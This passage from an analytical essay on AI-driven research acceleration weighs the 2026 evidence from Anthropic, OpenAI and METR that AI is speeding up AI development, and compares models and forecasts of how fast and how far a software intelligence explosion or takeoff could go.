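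Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be divided without limit. First, experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some computations must wait for the results of others. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment finish sooner. The company couldn't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test. Second, a million AI researchers would need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions deserve more effort.

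He calls the tools for doing this "parallelisation technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. In his model, a company's effective research is either the research inputs it has or the amount its parallelisation technology lets it use, whichever is smaller. As in the argument about experimental compute, extra researchers achieve nothing once another input runs short. But the scarce input here is a technology that research can improve, even when the stock of chips is fixed.

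The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling on usable research rises. Suppose a one per cent rise in efficiency raises this ceiling by p per cent. Once the ceiling limits research, the growth rate in Jones's equation is proportional to A<sup>λp − β</sup>, so growth accelerates only if r × p exceeds 1. The table uses r = 2 and λ = 1.

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
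| 1 or more | 0.71 | The usual explosion |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | A slower explosion |
| 0.5 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | Progress slows down |

The first three rows correspond to the cases Trammell distinguishes. An r above 1 is still necessary, because parallelisation technology can't make up for ideas that get harder to find too quickly. But it is no longer sufficient, since with an r of 1.2, p would also have to be above 0.83.

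Trammell gives no estimate of p and says researchers have barely studied it. He believes that in the past a shortage of research inputs usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work did. If that is right, the historical data behind estimates of r reveal little about p, because the ceiling seldom had any effect. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the same concern, that limited parallelisation makes Jones's equation unreliable far outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

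Trammell nevertheless thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs, so replacing people with AI might raise the ceiling sharply, though only once. Automation could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. Each automated researcher could become more intelligent, for instance, and AI systems presumably wouldn't leave to found rival companies.

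The similarity of AI researchers is also a drawback, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI research teams more varied than human ones, but considers the lack of variety a severe limitation at present. Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical, doubting in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents working in parallel will raise AI capabilities dramatically.

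A company that reached the ceiling could also adapt. Suppose its chips could run 20 million AI researchers but only a million could work together usefully. Running the other 19 million would achieve nothing, so the company could use their chips for experiments, or give each remaining researcher more computing power to think through its plans. The ceiling would then slow research less than if those chips sat idle, but a bigger workforce would no longer drive the acceleration.

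## Whether the acceleration of 2026 is self-sustaining

Until 2026 these theories had little to explain except steady growth. Then AI took over a sizeable share of the research at the leading companies, and data from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that progress had become much faster. This is the start of a software-driven explosion only if progress really is faster, AI is the cause, and the acceleration would continue if companies stopped adding chips and staff. The evidence for faster progress is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker, and the best available calculation suggests that the feedback loop can't yet sustain itself.

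### How much of the research AI does

In September Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, Claude worked at this level on about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, and none of the work was at AL5. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI. IT之家 puts the AL4 share below 1 per cent in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1 per cent in March.

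Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic relied on an AI system to judge how much AI had contributed. The share above a cut-off can also rise very quickly after a modest improvement if many tasks were just below it. If the 26 per cent had stopped taking any human time while the rest took as long as before, people would have done their work only 1.35 times as fast.

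OpenAI uses a different measure. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. But an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. More than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of their output was high-level planning.

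These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck by then. Each OpenAI researcher was running more experiments than ever in August, but the company notes that they also had much more compute.

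### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress itself. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

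METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

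That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later gains, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Part of the speed-up could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off advance and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and the later slope was 1.63 times as steep as the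 earlier one. This seems a fair way to treat the data, and it still leaves a substantial acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. A confidential version put the central estimate only slightly under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"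 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The change at OpenAI looks more dramatic. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

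OpenAI has tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

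Steady growth in effective compute can't produce such a bend. On the usual scaling curves, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the previous one, so the line should flatten. But the loss record alone doesn't show how much of the bend came from better software and how much from larger training runs, and the comparison depends on how slow OpenAI's progress was before the bend.

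gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong posts, argues that it was unusually slow. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and put its spare chips to use in a few larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. This explanation needs no help from AI researchers, and it predicts that loss will soon go back to falling more slowly. gw doesn't claim to know that it is true, but considers it the hypothesis to beat.

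Loss also diverges from other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a base model can become much better at prediction without improving as much on tests that let it reason at length. Kaplan points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss curve is therefore no reason to think that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

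### What else could have caused a speed-up

Compute and staff, the obvious alternatives to AI as explanations for the acceleration, were both already growing quickly before 2026. Steady growth of this kind can explain continued progress more easily than it can explain a change of pace. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

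Reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist makes the case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast that year, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

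This would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers are included. OpenAI's models were already improving at the faster rate before October 2025, so adding them raises the earlier rate and shrinks the apparent change. This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The earlier acceleration may also partly have reflected what companies were training for. Epoch AI found no sign of it in WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

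METR nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the *current* acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and its reasons are redacted. If the extra speed came entirely from reinforcement learning, the trend line should steepen once and then stay straight. If it came from AI systems doing research, the line should keep bending upwards as those systems improve. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish the two explanations.

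### How much faster researchers have become

Showing that AI is the cause would ideally involve comparing two companies that are identical except that only one uses AI. Even small experiments of this kind have become difficult. In February METR (2026) reported that many software developers were refusing to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

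Companies therefore rely on staff estimates of "uplift", meaning how many times as fast someone works with AI as without it. METR (2026) found serious faults in one such survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic counted one missing response as a negative one. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

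The amount of code merged provides an indirect estimate of the uplift from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above two from coding agents alone. The uplift is smaller than the increase in code because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing.

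By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was reporting a fourfold uplift in staff productivity. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the uplift was really fourfold and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of research labour would be enough to double progress.

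Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for software research, labour must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase in labour must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the increase in autumn 2026 is about tenfold.

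| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5× |
| Cotra, at the start of the acceleration | 4× to 9× |
| Cotra, after several months of it | About 10× |
| Anthropic, at the time of Mythos Preview | About 40× |

Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold with the company's internal models, which fits Cotra's estimate well. If doubling progress required the much higher uplift that Anthropic estimates, a twelvefold uplift couldn't have done it, and METR would have to be wrong about either the size of the acceleration or its cause. But the agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff reports only modestly supports METR, because self-reports have the faults described above and Cotra's figure rests on a simple formula.

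### Fifteen per cent a point

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how strongly each improvement leads to the next. In September Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this with public data. Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

r × 6.5 × u > 1

Here r is the returns to research, which they put at 1, and 6.5 is their estimate of the effect of efficiency on capability. The proportional increase in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is u. With r at 1, u must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

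The estimate of u comes from reports that AI engineers became about four times as productive while the index rose 16 points. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives about 0.087, or a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, well below the threshold.

Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. At 9 per cent a point, that raises research effort by about 48 per cent. But when r is 1, the same doubling also makes research twice as hard, so progress slows unless more people or chips make up the difference.

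The result is sensitive to r, and therefore to the disputed rate at which software has been improving:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Required increase in effort per point | Product at 9 per cent a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 19% | 0.47 |
| 3× | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop would already be self-sustaining if efficiency had been growing more than about sevenfold a year. However, with an elasticity of 6.5, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would by itself add 15 points a year to AECI. Before October 2025, AECI was rising by about that much in total, and larger training runs must have contributed part of the rise. So a tenfold gain and an elasticity of 6.5 are hard to believe together, unless training compute grew much less than outsiders assumed.

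The 9 per cent could also be too high. It is based on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to engineers' speed, but research also depends on chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, quadrupling labour alone only doubles research effort. The return would then fall to about 4 per cent a point and the product to 0.28.

### The September figure after METR's assessment

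Cunningham and colleagues noted that the return seemed to be increasing, so their average over a long period might understate its current level. METR's assessment, published two months later, found a faster pace, but this doesn't necessarily overturn their conclusion. The uplift may have grown a great deal because capability did, without any rise in the return per point.

dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that AECI was rising by about 29 points per year after October 2025. If we generously assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of that year and a tenfold uplift at the end, the return is the natural logarithm of 10 divided by 29, or 8 per cent per point. A twelvefold uplift gives 9 per cent. For the return to average 15 per cent, the uplift would have had to rise more than 80-fold in a year, and nobody has reported anything close to that.

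The feedback loop looks stronger, and more worrying, if the spring survey overstated the uplift and the autumn reports are accurate. If the uplift was fourfold in April, when Mythos Preview came out, and ten- to twelvefold in October, the return over those six months was 6 to 8 per cent a point. But suppose sceptics were right that the April figure was inflated, and the true uplift was only 1.6-fold, as *My picture of the present in AI* estimates for engineers. The return would then be 13 or 14 per cent a point, close to the threshold.

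A loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace of software progress. At a product of 0.56, each 1 per cent of efficiency gained from more staff and chips leads to another 0.56 per cent through the loop, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rate, software progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its former pace. That is within the two- to threefold range that Cotra infers from METR's estimate. Larger training runs would raise the pace further, because they also produce better AI researchers. If the inputs stopped growing, this kind of acceleration would fade.

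This makes METR's result weaker evidence of an explosion than it may appear. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That may well be right, but a company can cross it without being close to self-sustaining acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence against an early levelling-off, but the finding concerns a company whose chip supply is still growing fast.

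### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will change AI research as it has changed mathematics. He argues that current systems are exceptionally good at well-scoped problems because they are persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. They solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours even though, as Ord has argued, there is little evidence that they can come up with powerful questions or open new fields.

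Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand new concepts, so grinding through conjectures gives them only part of what they value. AI companies want methods that work, and would be happy with a thousand improvements that had no theory behind them. He cites the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was useful.

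METR's findings support part of Patel's argument, since the acceleration appears on well-specified tasks, as he would expect. He is also right that a company could improve its models a great deal without deep new ideas. The Transformer is a better example for his argument than many later advances would be, because in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments it beat the LSTM nearly eightfold even at a small scale. An AI system could therefore have noticed the improvement with small tests.

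But checking a proof takes very little compute, whereas testing a training method may take a large run. The NanoGPT speedrun is a closer comparison than mathematics, since it has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check. AI agents' progress on the speedrun soon levelled off, though METR didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. So far, the speedrun has seen less of a surge in results than mathematics has.

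Patel also cites companies' own figures, including the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads and the more than $7,000 a day that OpenAI's heaviest users spend on agents. Rising spending shows that researchers find agents useful. It may also mean that each unit of progress takes more compute, which would weaken a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

### Naam's doubt about a million agents

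Ramez Naam is sceptical of large crowds of agents working in parallel. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, which would be strong evidence against a broader claim than his, that agents contribute almost nothing. In a single summer, OpenAI's agents went from running for less time than its researchers worked to running for about three times as long, and the company believes they are meaningfully speeding up its research.

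Naam's doubt about crowds of agents is harder to test, because nobody has yet run a million agents on one research programme. Three agent-workdays per human workday gives each researcher only a small team. Cotra, who expects much faster progress than Naam does, compares the tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have got the same effect by hiring any number of people. So the gains of 2026 may have come mostly from making existing researchers faster, while people still chose the problems and coordinated the work. The gains are good evidence that AI can speed up a human research team, but weak evidence of how much a vastly larger workforce of agents would add.

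## How fast and how far the models say a takeoff would go

Takeoff forecasts estimate how long it would take to get from AI that does all AI research, or at least all of the coding, to AI that is far better than people at almost everything. These estimates range from a few months to many decades.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

The simulations that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran for Forethought begin when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. From then on the company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons.

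The initial speed-up is how much faster software then improves than it did between 2020 and 2024. Davidson and Houlden estimate it at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers who considered this situation expected overall progress to go 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden double that average to 10 for software alone, because they attribute half of past progress to software. When the same researchers estimated the gains from particular sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easier discoveries.

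For the returns to research, r, they use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In their model, r then falls by the same amount with every doubling of software, until it reaches zero at the best software possible. They put this ceiling 6 to 16 years of progress away at the recent pace. Extra AI labour has a limited effect because researchers duplicate one another's work and have a fixed supply of compute for experiments. In the median case, doubling the labour makes research 23 per cent faster.

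In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, more than three years of AI progress happens within one year in 57 per cent of runs, and more than ten years in 18 per cent, which they round to 60 and 20. These are years of overall progress, including gains from chips, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

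### One run in numbers

In the model, software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that this used to happen every three months. Since software supplied half of all progress, a year of overall progress equals eight doublings. The median ceiling is 11 years of overall progress away, or 88 doublings.

After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days. Each later one takes

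2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

times as long as the one before, where p is 0.3 and reflects the limited effect of extra labour. The table follows the median case.

| Doublings so far | r | Length of the next doubling | Time since automation | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | – | – |
| 15 | 1.00 | 9 days | 4.7 months | 1.9 years |
| 24 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.3 months | 3 years |
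| 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 11.7 months | 4.4 years |
| 49 | 0.53 | 3.1 months | 29 months | 6.1 years |

Progress accelerates only for the first five months, and at its peak the pace is a third higher than at the start. By the last row, software is improving slightly more slowly than it did under human researchers, with 39 doublings still to go before the ceiling. Most of the first year's progress in this run comes from the initial jump in pace. A constant eightfold pace would have produced four years of progress in that year, compared with 4.4 with the feedback loop.

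Other inputs give very different results. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the rest stay at their medians.

| Input | Low and high values | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 and 32 | 1.1 and 6.7 years |
| r | 0.4 and 3.6 | 1 and 11 years |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 and 16 years | 3.4 and 5.2 years |

With r at 3.6, software reaches the ceiling within the year. Of the three inputs, the ceiling has the weakest evidence but affects the first year least.

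Davidson and Houlden found that adding time for retraining hardly changed their results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent when they had AI take over research gradually, but they attribute the rise to the higher r and more distant ceiling they used in that version.

The events of 2026 make a sudden jump less likely. Cotra infers that software at Anthropic is already improving two to three times as fast as before. If so, a pace eight times that of 2020 to 2024 would be only about three or four times the current pace.

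### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) predicted a faster takeoff for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. They defined four milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help or additional training compute. They then divided these times by the speed-up they expected from AI at each stage.

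| From | To | Human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5×, rising to 25× | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25×, rising to 250× | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250×, rising to 2,000× | 2 months |

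The median for the whole takeoff is about one year, but the 80 per cent interval runs from three months to more than 70 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by assuming that it would take ten years of human research to build an AI equal to a typical researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the best one. Those five years multiply the total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They define the next gap as twice as large, so the total must grow by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. The later estimates depend heavily on the five-year guess. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead, the next gap would take 60 years.

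The speed-ups are also partly guesses. For the superhuman AI researcher, adding up individual sources of gain gave a factor of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. Two methods based on surveys gave factors of 24 and 26, but one relied on informal polls about how much researchers would slow down with less compute.

The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this median had moved somewhat later by publication, but that the team still thought the scenario's dates were close to the most likely year.

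### A successor built on research taste

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which a company's compute and staff keep growing. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding, then projects how research taste improves.

The modellers expect coding to matter less and less after that point, because a company can write code for far more experiments than it has the chips to run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates without more chips or better coding. They call this a "taste-only singularity", and it happens in 38 per cent of their simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per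 cent longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30 per cent less time.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. The model also has no separate limit on data, and Lifland thinks such a limit would probably delay automated coding.

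The key number is how fast taste improves, and there is little direct evidence for it. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI systems had moved from the level of weaker humans to that of stronger ones on other measures. But taste may improve more slowly than skills that a computer can score. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of how fast a takeoff will go less than its forecast of when one will begin.

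### Ten times as fast in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues made a simpler calculation from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, whose central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to A<sup>0.39</sup>, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take 17 months in total. After that, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take five weeks.

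This assumes that r stays the same and that neither compute nor data limits research. It is cautious in assuming that the first doubling takes as long as it did under human researchers. With Davidson and Houlden's eightfold jump, the 17 months would shrink to about two.

But a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries, whereas people working in parallel usually duplicate some of one another's work. The table keeps r at 1.39 and changes only λ.

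| λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.76 | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.9 years |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 6 years |

The value of 0.3 is Davidson and Houlden's median for the effect of extra labour when compute is fixed. In that row, efficiency would have to rise about a trillionfold, beyond their central estimate of the ceiling, before progress was ten times as fast. So an r well above 1 doesn't guarantee that progress will ever reach that speed.

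### What would end a takeoff

Acceleration always stops eventually. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The population reached 6.4 billion around 2000 and has not doubled since.

In AI, growing difficulty could end the acceleration long before progress reaches any absolute limit. Burtsev shows that a self-amplifying period can stop for this reason alone. The current way of building AI could also run out of improvements soon after research is automated, or AI researchers might find a better way. Davidson and Houlden use smooth curves that allow for neither possibility, so they probably underestimate the chances of both a very small takeoff and a very large one.

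The absolute limit on software progress is the best possible software for a given set of chips. To estimate how far away that limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10<sup>24</sup> operations and suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes 10<sup>28</sup> to train. Both figures are uncertain, so they estimate that AI training could become 100 to a million times as efficient before it matched human learning.

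Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways to improve on human learning. The largest gain comes from more data. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one a second. The Chinchilla rule for language models would call for about 20 pieces of data per connection, so they guess that more data could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Other gains might come from better teaching material, from learning rules that biology can't use, and from AI systems sharing their internal states directly instead of talking. Together, the seven factors multiply efficiency by a further 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, but Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10<sup>10</sup> because some gains may overlap.

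None of this is close to a measurement, because the Chinchilla rule describes Transformers and may not apply to brains, and most of the other factors are guesses. Even the low end of the total, a millionfold, is far more than the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain for 2012 to 2023. Most of that gain depended on larger training runs. Chan and colleagues call the distance to the limits uncertain. That seems right, so forecasts of how far a takeoff would go deserve less trust than forecasts of its first year.

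### When compute grows as well

If the stock of chips can grow, a takeoff could also come from AI that designs better chips and robots that build more chip factories. Forethought puts r at about 1 for software and well above 1 for chip design. For chip production, it argues that twice as many robots could build at least twice as much, so r is at least 1 unless raw materials run short.

The r values of different loops add up, because better software and better chips both enlarge the same AI workforce. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip design, neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they would have an r of 1.3. Ignoring regulation and other human obstacles, Forethought gives a 50 per cent chance that progress accelerates through software alone, about 75 per cent with chip design included, and about 90 per cent with chip production as well. These figures don't measure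 how fast progress would be, and a loop that runs through new factories may take years to complete.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. It adds an economic loop, where AI raises output and some of the extra income pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

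The condition can be written as a largest eigenvalue above 1, where the eigenvalue is a number that summarises how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself. Suppose that each 1 per cent gain in software leads to further gains of 0.8 per cent in software and 0.2 per cent in chips, and each 1 per cent gain in chips leads to gains of 0.5 per cent in software and 0.6 per cent in chips. Alone, either sector's gains would shrink each round, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. Together, the sectors settle into a pattern in which software progresses about twice as fast as chips and each round of gains is about 3 per cent larger than the last. The largest eigenvalue is therefore about 1.03, so growth accelerates.

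In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. In a World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists report that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would also be enough. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have been so high.

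Six years looks too short for a process so dependent on hardware. TSMC needs at least five years for a new chip technology, so six years would allow only about one new generation unless AI also made factories much faster to build. The 13 per cent threshold also depends on past returns to research, and economists have mostly tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the threshold with economic loops as future work.

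Jones and Tonetti also model an economy in which AI automates both production and research, but they forecast a much slower takeoff. Growth accelerates over the next 75 years, yet output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They base the pace of automation on historical evidence, and the tasks that people still perform limit how much automating the others raises output. Their forecast is for total output, so AI research itself could speed up much more. Even so, the six-year result depends heavily on automation spreading faster than it has in the past.

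### Why the forecasts differ so much

Most of the spread between the takeoff forecasts comes from one assumption about how much plentiful AI labour can speed up research when experiments are limited. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments at 1, which means that enough labour can speed up research without limit. If the elasticity were 0.71 and the two inputs had equal weights, research could become at most 5.7 times as fast. That would allow at most 2.9 years of overall progress in one year, slightly less than the three years they consider probable.

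Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is even more sensitive, because its last two stages require speed-ups of up to 2,000 times. If research on a fixed stock of chips could go at most 30 times as fast as it would with people alone, those stages would take at least 3.8 years instead of about six months. That limit would hardly affect Davidson and Houlden's median run, in which software never improves more than about 11 times as fast as before.

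The AI Futures Model makes the assumption in another form, in the rate at which better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more than evidence about the inputs. The calculation by Chan and colleagues supports his view, since changing λ while keeping r the same gives anything from one and a half to six years.

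### What experts and superforecasters expect

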